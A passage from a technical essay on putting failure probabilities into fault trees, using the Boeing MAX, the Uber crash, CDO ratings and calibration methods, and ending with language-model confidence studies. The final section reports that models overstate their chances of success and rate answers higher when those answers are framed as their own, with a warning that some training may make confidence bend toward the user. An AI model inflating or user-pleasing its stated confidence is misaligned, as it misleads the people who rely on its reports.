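| Crews fail to recover | Aircraft lost per flight hour | Compared with the catastrophic limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10,000 | 10⁻¹¹ | 100 times lower |
| 1 time in 100 | 10⁻⁹ | equal |
| 1 time in 10 | 10⁻⁸ | 10 times higher |
| 1 time in 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50 times higher |

A single sensor was therefore good enough only if at least 99 crews in 100 recovered. Three MAX flights are known to have had the fault. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to switch off the electric stabiliser controls, then landed safely. The other two crews didn't recover. Three flights are too few for a good estimate, and two of them had the same faulty sensor. But two losses in three would be very surprising if crews failed only once in 100.

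During development, Boeing also raised MCAS's maximum stabiliser movement at low speed from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The NTSB notes that Boeing then had pilots reassess the hazards in a simulator and kept the same classification. But AirlineRatings reports that Indonesian investigators found Boeing hadn't tested the full 2.5 degrees at low speed in the simulator or looked at repeated false activations. This is the same kind of mistake as calibrating a classifier on daytime data and using it at night.

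The main defence of Boeing's engineers is that they followed the rules. The NTSB found their assumptions consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The Indonesian investigators concluded that, given those assumptions, the single-sensor design "met all certification requirements". The NTSB addressed its recommendations to the FAA and asked it to examine the same assumptions for other airliners.

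### The regulator's estimate after the first crash

In December 2018, between the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, the FAA calculated that if nobody fixed the problem, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have 15.4 fatal accidents over 45 years, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). The National Academies list fleet age, flying hours, the statistical pattern of failures and the outcomes of past events among the inputs to the FAA's method.

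The estimate is about one crash every three years for the whole future fleet. If each aircraft flew for 45 years, it implies 15.4 / (4,800 × 45) = 0.00007 crashes per aircraft per year. About 250 aircraft were in service at the time of the first crash, and the second came 132 days later. At the estimated rate, the chance of another crash within that time was about 0.6%. Doubling the number of aircraft to allow for new deliveries raises it only to 1.3%. One early crash can't prove the estimate wrong, but it suggests that the true rate was higher.

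Even the FAA's figure was high. At 2,000 flight hours a year, it corresponds to 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per hour, 36 times the limit for catastrophic failures. Congressman Peter DeFazio said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents, and asked why the FAA hadn't grounded the MAX.

The FAA had instead ordered a flight manual change in November 2018 that told pilots how to recognise the fault and to leave the electric stabiliser controls switched off. This again relied on the pilots' response. Flight data suggest that the Ethiopian crew did switch the controls off, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance. The controls also appear to have been on again shortly before the crash, when MCAS moved the stabiliser once more.

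In Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*, an FAA spokesman said the danger had been clear from the start, the analysis only helped decide on a response, and such analyses often overstate risk for safety's sake. Boeing said its actions and the FAA's had been consistent with the analysis and established process. An expert panel of the National Academies later reviewed the FAA's method and made 13 recommendations. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that the FAA refused to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the panel.

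### Mortgage securities before 2008

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of loans or bonds that pays its investors in a fixed order. Investors in the top slice lose money only if defaults exceed a certain share of the pool. Like the freight train's three-module detector, the top slice fails only when many parts fail together. Before 2008, rating agencies estimated a default probability for each asset and combined the estimates using an assumed correlation between defaults.

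A common tool for this was the Gaussian copula. It gives each loan i a hidden value

Xᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ,

where M is a condition shared by all the loans, such as the housing market, and Zᵢ is specific to one borrower. Both follow a standard bell curve. The loan defaults if Xᵢ falls below a threshold, which analysts set to match the loan's own default probability p. The number ρ is the correlation between the hidden values, not between the defaults themselves. For a very large pool, the chance that more than a share k of the loans default is

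Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(k)) / √ρ],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. In an invented CDO, the top slice loses money if more than 20% of the loans default:

| Assumed correlation ρ | Chance of loss if p = 5% | Chance of loss if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.011% | 2.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.37% | 6.3% |
| 0.20 | 2.3% | 12% |
| 0.30 | 4.3% | 15% |

An analyst who used 5% and 0.05 when the true values were 10% and 0.20 would understate the risk by a factor of about 1,000, even though neither input would look wildly wrong by itself.

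The rating agency Standard & Poor's gave its top-rated collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. About 28% defaulted, more than 200 times the estimate, according to Nate Silver's 2012 book on forecasting. When house prices fell across the United States, borrowers in different regions defaulted together. Many CDOs also held the lower slices of other mortgage pools, which tend to fail at the same time once losses in those pools pass a certain level.

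Rating executives told Congress that almost nobody had expected such a severe fall in house prices. This is a partial defence, because the calculation needed only a realistic probability of such a fall and an estimate of how many loans would then default, not a forecast that it would happen. Critics also blame the fact that the banks selling the securities paid for the ratings. We can't tell from the default rates alone how much of the error came from that influence and how much was honest, or how much came from the correlation and how much from the individual default probabilities.

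Fog could make the train's errors occur together, as the housing market did with mortgage defaults, so a correlation measured only in clear weather could be far too low.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car with an automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At about 44 miles per hour, the car was then roughly 110 metres away, several times the distance it needed to brake.

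Uber's driving system changed its classification of a woman crossing the road several times, between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object, often a stationary one, although she was moving steadily. The system detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting in such cases, to avoid braking hard for false alarms.

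The changing labels showed that the classifier was uncertain, but the prediction step didn't make proper use of that uncertainty. It could have combined the possibilities:

P(object enters the car's path) = sum over classes of P(class) × P(object enters the path | class, earlier positions).

Suppose the classifier gave 40% to "vehicle", 35% to "bicycle" and 25% to "other", and the earlier positions implied a 90% chance of crossing the car's path for each class. The overall chance of crossing would be 90%, whichever class scored highest. If the software instead picks "other", discards the earlier positions and assumes that a new object stands still, the predicted chance may be close to zero. Better calibration of the class scores would not have helped, because the error came after the classifier produced them.

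The NTSB named the safety operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. She had been looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Uber used the one-second delay because needless hard braking can also cause crashes. It relied on the operator to intervene in time if the automation failed, just as Boeing relied on pilots.

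The crash also shows that the invented train's fault tree is missing an event. The tree has an event for a detector that misses an obstacle, but the Uber car's sensors did detect Herzberg, and a test that counted detected and missed pedestrians could have counted her as a success. The tree also needs an event in which a detector finds an obstacle but the software fails to brake for it, and the 4% miss rate doesn't measure how often that happens.

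## What should go into the calculation, and how can component estimates be combined?

Even a complete fault tree needs a sound probability for each event. For a learned component, engineers can estimate this probability by counting errors, provided they count separately for each kind of situation and allow for how little data some situations offer. Combining the estimates is harder, because one component's error counts don't show when the others fail.

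### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper is software that surrounds a learned component and estimates how likely its current output is to be wrong. Kläs and Sembach (2019) introduced the idea, using traffic-sign recognition as their example. The wrapper ignores the component's own confidence score and treats the component as a black box. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how engineers build one:

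1. They list factors that could make an input harder, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens, and find a way to measure each one in operation. For rain, this could be a rain sensor.
2. They run the component on labelled training data and record the factors for each input and whether the output was right.
3. They fit a decision tree that uses the factors to split the inputs into groups with similar error rates.
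4. They run the component on fresh data that represent the conditions of use, and count the errors in each group again. The first counts are unreliable because the tree chose its splits to fit them.
5. For each group, they calculate an upper bound on the error rate at a chosen confidence level.

In operation, the wrapper measures the factors, finds the matching group and outputs that group's bound. It also checks whether the component is outside its intended area of use, for example by comparing a car's GPS position with the region the engineers designed for.

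The earlier records of 10,000 obstacle encounters show how this would work on the train. This table adds 20 encounters in fog:

| Situation | Encounters | Misses | Observed miss rate | Upper bound (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% | 0.64% |
| Night | 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% | 6.8% |
| Fog | 20 | 0 | 0% | 14% |

Fog has the highest bound, even though the detector has never missed an obstacle in it, because 20 encounters are too few to show that misses are rare. A confidence score does not reflect how small that sample is.

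Engineers can put the bounds into the AND gate one situation at a time. If the second safeguard failed on 90 of the daytime obstacles and 200 of the night-time ones, its bounds are 1.2% and 22%. Leaving fog aside, the probability that both components fail is then at most 0.9 × 0.0064 × 0.012 + 0.1 × 0.068 × 0.22 = 0.0016. This is above the example's true value of 0.0011, whereas multiplying the overall averages gave 0.00029. The calculation still assumes that the components fail independently within each situation. Each of the four bounds also has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so engineers can be only 80% confident that all four hold.

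A decision tree can give very different estimates for pedestrians 14.9 and 15.1 metres away, because it may put them in different groups. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother methods on simulated pedestrians. The best was a random forest, which averages many trees. Its Brier score was slightly better than the single tree's (0.119 against 0.122, where lower is better). But the part of the score that measures poor calibration was 0.113, against 0.0007 for the single tree, and about half of that came from underestimating the error rate, so the single tree is the better choice for a risk calculation.

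### Several pictures of one traffic sign

Multiplying a wrapper's estimates for successive pictures is as tempting as multiplying confidence scores. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. They used 1,307 series of photographs, each taken as a car approached a German traffic sign, and added realistic rain, haze, dirt and blur. A classifier labelled up to ten pictures of each sign, and the most frequent label became the final answer. By the tenth picture, that answer was wrong 3.7% of the time.

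The researchers compared four ways to estimate the chance that the vote was wrong:

| Rule | Brier score | Part due to underestimating errors |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the uncertainties of the pictures | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Take the lowest uncertainty | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Take the highest uncertainty | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Fit a new wrapper to the whole series | 0.0356 | 0 |

Multiplying the estimates gave overconfident results at almost every level, because rain or dirt that spoils one picture usually spoils the next. Taking the highest value was safe but far too cautious. The new wrapper did best, and its most useful inputs were the share of pictures that agreed with the vote and the total certainty behind them. For 66% of cases, it gave an upper bound of 0.72% at 99.9% confidence.

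Establishing that bound would take about 960 independent tests without an error. The calibration data came from only 392 series of pictures, each altered in 28 ways, so many of them showed the same sign. If the calculation counted every picture as a separate test, the true confidence in the bound is below 99.9%.

A system also needs a rule for acting on these estimates. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) simulated a vehicle that follows another and estimates how well the leader's tyres grip the road. In the simplest version, the follower assumes the worst case whenever the uncertainty exceeds a limit. A more flexible version chooses the grip value whose uncertainty just meets the limit. Combining this version with a limit that adapts to the situation reduced the average safe distance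 from 14.7 to 10.4 metres for a fast-reacting controller.

If a system relies on several uncertain estimates, engineers can divide the acceptable uncertainty among them. Each estimate then has a stricter limit, so the system has to assume the worst case more often. The simulation used limits of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and assumed that estimation errors follow a bell curve. A wrapper would need about seven million error-free tests in one group to support the limit of 1 in a million at 99.9% confidence. The study leaves open how to handle dependence between the uncertainties of different components.

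### What a pooled figure hides

In the CUBICS method, engineers define the situations themselves by combining conditions such as weather and time of day. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) applies the method to an object detector on a large collection of driving scenes. The detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, a recall (the share of real objects found) of 0.653. The sample is so large that the margin of error is only about 0.6 percentage points, which makes the figure look certain.

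| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

Each situation's estimate includes one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so 5 out of 22 becomes 6 out of 24. This matters most when data are scarce. The test set contained a single truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS gives a recall of 0.33 for that situation, with very high uncertainty, whereas a plain count would give zero.

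Twenty-two people are too few to estimate recall in fog precisely. But if the true recall were 0.653, the chance of detecting five or fewer of them would be below 1 in 10,000, assuming the 22 results were independent. They may not have been, since several of the people could have been in the same photograph.

Herd and colleagues also combined the situations into one overall estimate, weighted by how often each occurred. The recall was again 0.653, but their measure of uncertainty was 21 times higher than for the pooled count. This is equivalent to having about 1,150 observations instead of 24,650, and it raises the margin of error to nearly three percentage points. The separate estimates for each situation are more useful in a fault tree than the overall estimate, because engineers can reweight them when the timetable changes and multiply them within each situation at an AND gate.

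The system's classification of its situation may be uncertain. If it assigns an 80% probability to rain and 20% to dry weather, CUBICS counts a miss as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 in dry weather. Assigning results to the wrong situation distorts an estimate more when there is little data for it. When Herd and colleagues wrongly assigned some clear-day results to fog, even a small number visibly raised the estimate for fog.

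The number of situations is a bigger obstacle. Ten conditions with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations, and most would have no data. CUBICS also gives old results the same weight as new ones and can't account for a situation that nobody has listed. Herd and colleagues tested it on single components and left combining components to future work.

### Conformal prediction

With conformal prediction, engineers choose the acceptable error rate first and adjust the output to meet it. The output becomes a set of possible answers. If the chosen error rate is α, the guarantee is

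P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) emphasises that conformal prediction works with any trained model and needs no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. It requires the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this condition as weaker than independent draws from one distribution.

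On the train, engineers could record the classifier's "obstacle" score for 999 real obstacles and include "obstacle" in the set whenever a new score is at least as high as the tenth-lowest of these. The train brakes if the set includes "obstacle". A new obstacle's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and the train misses the obstacle only if its score is among the ten lowest. The miss rate is therefore at most 10/1,000 = 1%, however badly calibrated the scores are. With a poor classifier, the train would still meet this limit but would brake for many shadows.

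This gives the fault tree a miss rate per obstacle, which a raw confidence score does not. But it can't produce very small probabilities from small samples. Using the lowest of the 999 scores as the threshold would guarantee a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, and guaranteeing 1 in a million would take almost a million obstacles.

The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. They collect only one, and about one set in 20 would produce a detector that misses more than 1.6% of obstacles. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) provides a guarantee about the coverage of a single predictor. On the train, engineers could use the fifth-lowest score instead of the tenth-lowest and be 95% confident that their detector misses no more than 1% of obstacles.

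The guarantee averages over conditions too, so a detector could meet the 1% limit overall and still miss 5.5% of obstacles at night. Engineers can set a separate threshold for each condition if they have enough data. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs et al., 2023) compared the two methods and found uncertainty wrappers more reliable for estimating the uncertainty of a single answer. Combining both methods gave prediction sets the best coverage within separate conditions.

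### Adding error allowances

Conformal guarantees are easy to combine when a system needs every component to be right. Suppose the train's braking software uses sets of possible values for three things: whether there is an obstacle, how far away it is and how slippery the rails are. If the software chooses an action that is safe for every combination of values in the sets, it can go wrong only when at least one set leaves out the truth. The probability of that is at most the sum of the error allowances:

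P(at least one set is wrong) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃.

Allowances of 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.2% therefore guarantee a total of at most 1%. This holds whether the components fail independently, always together or never together, because the allowances are added in the same way as probabilities at an OR gate. But smaller allowances produce larger sets. Splitting 1% among ten components would leave an average of 0.1% each, and the train might have to run very slowly to stay safe for every combination.

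Conformal prediction is much less useful for redundant components. If two detectors each have an allowance of 1%, the Fréchet bounds guarantee only that both miss an obstacle at most 1% of the time, the same as for one detector. To support a figure near 0.01%, engineers would still have to show that the detectors rarely fail together. They could instead treat the pair as one system, give each obstacle the higher of the two detectors' scores and calibrate a single threshold on those scores. The threshold would then reflect any dependence in the calibration data, but guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 0.01% would require about 10,000 obstacles in that data.

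A change in conditions breaks exchangeability, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) warns that conformal methods may lose their coverage as a result unless researchers extend them. A conformal threshold would not have changed when the new timetable raised the miss rate from 1% to 3.5%. Adding allowances doesn't help, because one change in the weather can invalidate them all at once.

Engineers can still limit the miss rate when conditions change if they know the largest share of obstacles that could be of a new kind. If at most a share δ of obstacles are of a kind missing from the calibration data, and the rest still resemble that data, the miss rate is at most (1 − δ)α + δ, where α is the limit for the familiar obstacles. With α = 1% and δ = 5%, the limit is 5.95%, of which 5 percentage points come from the new obstacles.

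### Combining confidence in separate assumptions

The monitors of Ruchkin and colleagues, which estimate whether the assumptions behind a safety proof hold, do their work while the system is running.

Before combining the monitors' outputs, Ruchkin and colleagues recalibrate each monitor on labelled data with Platt scaling. If a monitor outputs m, the corrected value is

m′ = 1 / (1 + e^(c × ln(m/(1 − m)) + d)),

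where c and d come from fitting the formula to held-out data. With c = −1 and d = 0, nothing changes. With c = −0.5 and d = 0, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81. Engineers can also make the fit penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence.

If safety requires both of two assumptions, the simplest rule is to multiply the corrected confidences, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Ruchkin and colleagues prove a limit on the error this can cause. Let e₁ and e₂ be the largest calibration errors of the two monitors at any score, and σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations of their outputs. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the product is then at most the larger of

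4e₁e₂ and σ₁σ₂ + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂.

The proof needs three conditions:

- Among moments with the same combined confidence, whether one assumption holds is independent of whether the other does.
- Once a monitor's output is known, the combined confidence adds no information about that monitor's assumption.
- Each monitor's output varies no more among moments with the same combined confidence than it does overall.

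Ruchkin and colleagues say that the first condition was roughly true in their case studies, and that the third always held in their experiments, although it is hard to prove. They consider it cautious to treat the assumptions as independent unless those assumptions share a cause of failure. That is right for redundant sensors, where only one has to work. But when both assumptions must hold, a shared cause makes the probability that both hold higher than the product of their separate probabilities, because they tend to fail together. Treating them as independent is then cautious.

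Both case studies need both assumptions to hold, so in fault-tree terms they test an OR gate, where dependence causes little error. Their good results are therefore not evidence that multiplying failure probabilities works at an AND gate.

A second theorem gives an upper bound on the combined confidence's ECE as a prediction of actual safety. The bound is the confidence's ECE for the assumptions plus two terms, which are small only if the system is rarely safe outside the verified model or when an assumption fails. If the system often stays safe in those cases, a confidence that is accurate about the assumptions will underestimate safety.

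### The mountain car and the underwater vehicle

The first case study simulated a car with too little power to climb a hill directly. It has to reverse up the opposite slope to gain speed, and it counts as safe if it reaches the top within 110 steps. One monitor estimated whether the starting position and sensor noise were within the range covered by the proof. The other tested whether the last six observations fitted the model of the car's movement. The second case study simulated an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, with a 33% chance that a fin would jam.

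This table shows how well each estimate matched actual safety. The worst bin is the one of the ten with the largest gap between average confidence and the observed frequency of safe outcomes.

| Estimate | Car: ECE | Car: worst bin | Underwater vehicle: ECE | Underwater vehicle: worst bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.111 | 0.399 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.239 | 0.327 |
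| Product | 0.129 | 0.280 | 0.107 | 0.343 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.188 | 0.417 |
| Logistic regression on joint data | 0.129 | 0.294 | 0.079 | 0.402 |
| Bayesian rule on joint data | 0.328 | 0.572 | 0.140 | 0.445 |

The first monitor in the car had an ECE of only 0.021 for its own assumption but 0.285 for safety, because the car could also fail if the other assumption was wrong. The product reduced the error by about half. In the underwater vehicle, the product was no real improvement on the first monitor alone, since the difference of 0.004 is much smaller than the variation between repeated tests.

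Logistic regression fits a formula to examples in which both monitors ran and the researchers knew whether the assumptions held. In the car, it did as well as the product, and in the underwater vehicle it did better. The Bayesian rule used the same kind of data but had the highest ECE in the car. It updates its confidence at every step as if each pair of monitor outputs were new evidence, but successive outputs are based on overlapping observations, which may be why it did badly.

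The worst-bin errors matter more for a risk calculation. In the car, the product's confidence was up to 18 percentage points too high in one bin, so a confidence of 0.95 could mean a 77% chance of safety. The theorem is little help here, because inserting the monitors' own worst-bin errors, 0.157 and 0.322, gives a limit of at least 0.53. The product's measured ECE for the assumptions was much lower, at 0.087.

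A heavier penalty on overconfidence had mixed results. In the underwater vehicle, the product stopped overestimating safety, but its ECE rose from 0.107 to 0.310. In the car, the product's largest overestimate hardly changed. The second monitor's estimates had become more conservative on average but less conservative when its confidence was above 90%, where caution matters most.

Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning, not for the final decision about safety. Engineers could then measure how often the warning fails and put that rate into the fault tree, as in the gate formula for an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector.

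### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can include the shared causes that a product of confidences leaves out. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table for each event, giving its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. For the train, arrows would run from "night" to both "detector misses" and "second safeguard fails". With the earlier miss rates, the network gives an overall probability of 0.001145 that both fail. At night, this probability rises to 0.055 × 0.20 = 0.011.

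The result depends on having the right arrows. If an engineer forgot the arrow from "night" to the second safeguard, the network would use that safeguard's average failure rate of 2.9% at all times. The joint probability would then be 0.00029 overall and 0.0016 at night, and the night-time figure would be about a seventh of the true value.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) converts a fault tree into such a network for a self-parking car. Each event in the tree becomes an event in the network, and readings of rain, fog, light and speed update the probabilities as the car drives. The network also uses the neural network's uncertainty as an input, estimated by switching off random parts of the neural network and measuring how much its output varies.

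Their AND gates multiply the probabilities of the input events, which is correct only if those events are independent given the observed conditions. Experts usually supply the first version of the tables, and engineers can later refine them with simulated or real data. The researchers demonstrated the system in a driving simulator, where it displayed a confidence value, but they did not report how often that value was right.

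Hartsell and colleagues' ReSonAte framework (2021) uses bow-tie diagrams, which show a hazard's causes on one side and its consequences on the other. Ruchkin and colleagues describe it as estimating risk from the probabilities of failures given the system's state. They compare it to their own Bayesian rule and note that such methods need either data from all the monitors at once or strong independence assumptions. The rule's poor result in the mountain car shows that joint data alone don't ensure good calibration, though it doesn't test ReSonAte itself.

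### Markov models

A fault tree treats each demand as a single event, but driving a train involves many decisions, and each one affects what the train's camera sees next. A Markov model describes this as a series of steps between states, where a state might combine the train's speed and its distance from an obstacle. The probability of each step depends only on the current state.

In such a model, engineers can describe the detector with a confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each answer in each true situation. The matrix might show that the detector reports 90% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 1% of pictures of a clear track. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) estimates these probabilities from recorded sensor data, separately for each environment, and combines them with models of the controller and the vehicle's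 movement. Software can then calculate the probability that the whole system reaches a dangerous state.

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) uses Markov models to design the controller itself. Its DeepDECS method uses verification techniques for neural networks to capture how uncertain the perception is. It then generates controllers that provably meet the safety requirements in the resulting model, though the proof applies to the real system only as far as the model's probabilities are accurate.

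These probabilities come from limited data. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises several earlier methods because they don't guarantee coverage for a finite sample. If a detector made no mistakes on 200 pictures of some state, the matrix would contain a zero, but by the 3/n rule the true error rate could be 1.5%. Engineers could enter that upper bound instead of the zero.

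Errors that persist from frame to frame are a more serious problem. If the state includes only distance and speed, the model treats a miss in one frame as independent of a miss in the next, the same mistake as in the earlier example of ten frames of one car. Engineers can fix this by adding to the state whatever makes errors persist, such as the type of obstacle, but they have to know which types the detector can't recognise and how common they are.

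### The methods compared

With any of these methods, engineers can conclude that redundant components rarely fail together only if they assume it or supply data on both components running at the same time.

| Method | Data needed | Dependence assumed | Guarantee | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty wrapper | Fresh, representative labelled data for each group | Independent test examples within a group | Upper bound on each group's error rate at a chosen confidence | Multiplying the estimates for successive pictures is overconfident |
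| CUBICS | Labelled results with the conditions recorded | Independent outcomes and a constant error rate within each situation | None, but it reports its uncertainty | Many combinations of conditions have little or no data |
| Conformal prediction with added allowances | Labelled data exchangeable with those met in use | None between components | Total error is at most the sum of the allowances | Loses coverage under shift and gives no credit for redundancy |
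| Product of monitors | Separate calibration data for each monitor | Assumptions independent given the combined confidence | Limit on the ECE, often too loose to use | Worst-bin errors of 0.28 and 0.34 in the two case studies |
| Logistic regression on monitors | Joint data on all monitors and assumptions | None, but the fitted formula must suit the data | None | Worst-bin errors of 0.29 and 0.40 |
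| Bayesian network | Expert judgement or joint data for the tables | Independence wherever an arrow is missing | Correct results only if the arrows and tables are right | A forgotten shared cause makes joint failures look rare |
| Markov model with a confusion matrix | Labelled sensor data for each state and environment | Errors at successive steps independent given the state | Proofs about the model, not the real system | Errors that persist from one picture to the next |

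## Does the same reasoning apply to language models?

The rules are the same for a language model, but it offers several numbers that look like a failure probability, and they refer to different events. Suppose the railway uses a language model to read track inspectors' reports and answer "yes" or "no" to whether each one describes a dangerous defect. The fault tree needs the share of dangerous defects for which the model answers "no". Engineers could more easily get one of these scores:

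| Score | How engineers get it | Event it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read the probability that the model gives to "no" as its next word | The model writes "no" |
| P(True) | Show the model an answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of "true" | The model writes "true" about that answer |
| Stated percentage | Ask the model how likely its answer is to be right | The answer is right, but the number is only more generated text |
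| Agreement between samples | Ask the same question many times and count the answers with the same meaning | Another sample gives the same answer |

Most of these scores measure how likely the model is to write an answer, which can match the chance that the answer is right. A model trained to predict text does best when the probability it gives each continuation matches how often that continuation appears in similar texts. If 70% of similar reports turned out to describe dangerous defects, the best prediction is a 70% probability of "yes". A model trained to give the best answer should write "yes" every time, so its probability for "yes" moves towards 100% even if it has learned nothing new about defects.

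The probability a model assigns to a sentence also depends on its wording. "The rail is cracked" and "there is a crack in the rail" mean the same thing, so each can have a low probability even if the model almost always reports a crack. Researchers get around this by sampling many answers and measuring what share have the same meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory that this share should be calibrated for a model trained only to predict text, if the questions resemble the training data and the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after training on human preferences or with reinforcement learning.

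### Calibration before and after chat training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of a language model's calibration before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after its initial training on text and less so after this further training.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) makes the same comparison for six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using an exam-style test covering 57 subjects. Further training and the chat format together raised average accuracy from 68% to 73%, but also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities from 0.06 to 0.22. The training caused most of the increase in ECE.

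They then asked the models how likely a given answer was to be right. The same answer scored higher when the prompt presented it as the model's own than when it presented it as the user's, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True) and 18 for stated percentages. A failure probability can't depend on who typed the answer, so at least one of the two scores must be wrong. Presenting the answer as the user's improved calibration. However, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that training on human preferences can make models adjust their confidence to agree with the user, so this remedy may distort the scores in another way.

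OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) attributes hallucinations to training and tests that reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting uncertainty earns. Ordinary fine-tuning can also harm calibration. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026), Xie, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on science questions. Its ECE reached a minimum early and then rose, while accuracy barely improved. They saw the same pattern in image classifiers, which fits the explanation Guo and colleagues suggested in 2017.

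### Stated confidence and actual success

Companies often don't reveal the token probabilities of their best models, so researchers mostly test the confidence percentages that models state. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among the four options and always stating 25%.

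Other tests from 2026 show how much the result depends on the task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on reading values from charts. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had models repair software and then review the repairs. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) gave a model 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics.

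| Model | Task | Average stated chance of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Reading charts | 89% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reading charts | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reading charts | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | Repairing software | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Repairing software | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Repairing software | 77% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Resolving open conjectures | 62% | 10% |

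GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost matched its accuracy on charts, but the Ultra version overestimated its chances sixfold on open mathematics. Its estimates implied that it would resolve about 54 conjectures, and it resolved nine. Part of the gap probably comes from selection, because the model chose conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving, and selecting for high estimates tends to favor ones that are too high.

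The estimates were still useful to a mathematician choosing where to spend effort. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. Fault tree calculations, however, need accurate probabilities as well as a useful ranking.

Some models' confidence scores are much more accurate when the models are most confident. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on mathematical proofs and found an overall calibration error of 0.12 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1. At the highest confidence level, the error fell to 0.008 for GPT-5.2 but was still 0.12 for Gemini. An error of 0.008 is still eight times as large as a failure probability of 1 in 1,000.

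### Tasks with many steps

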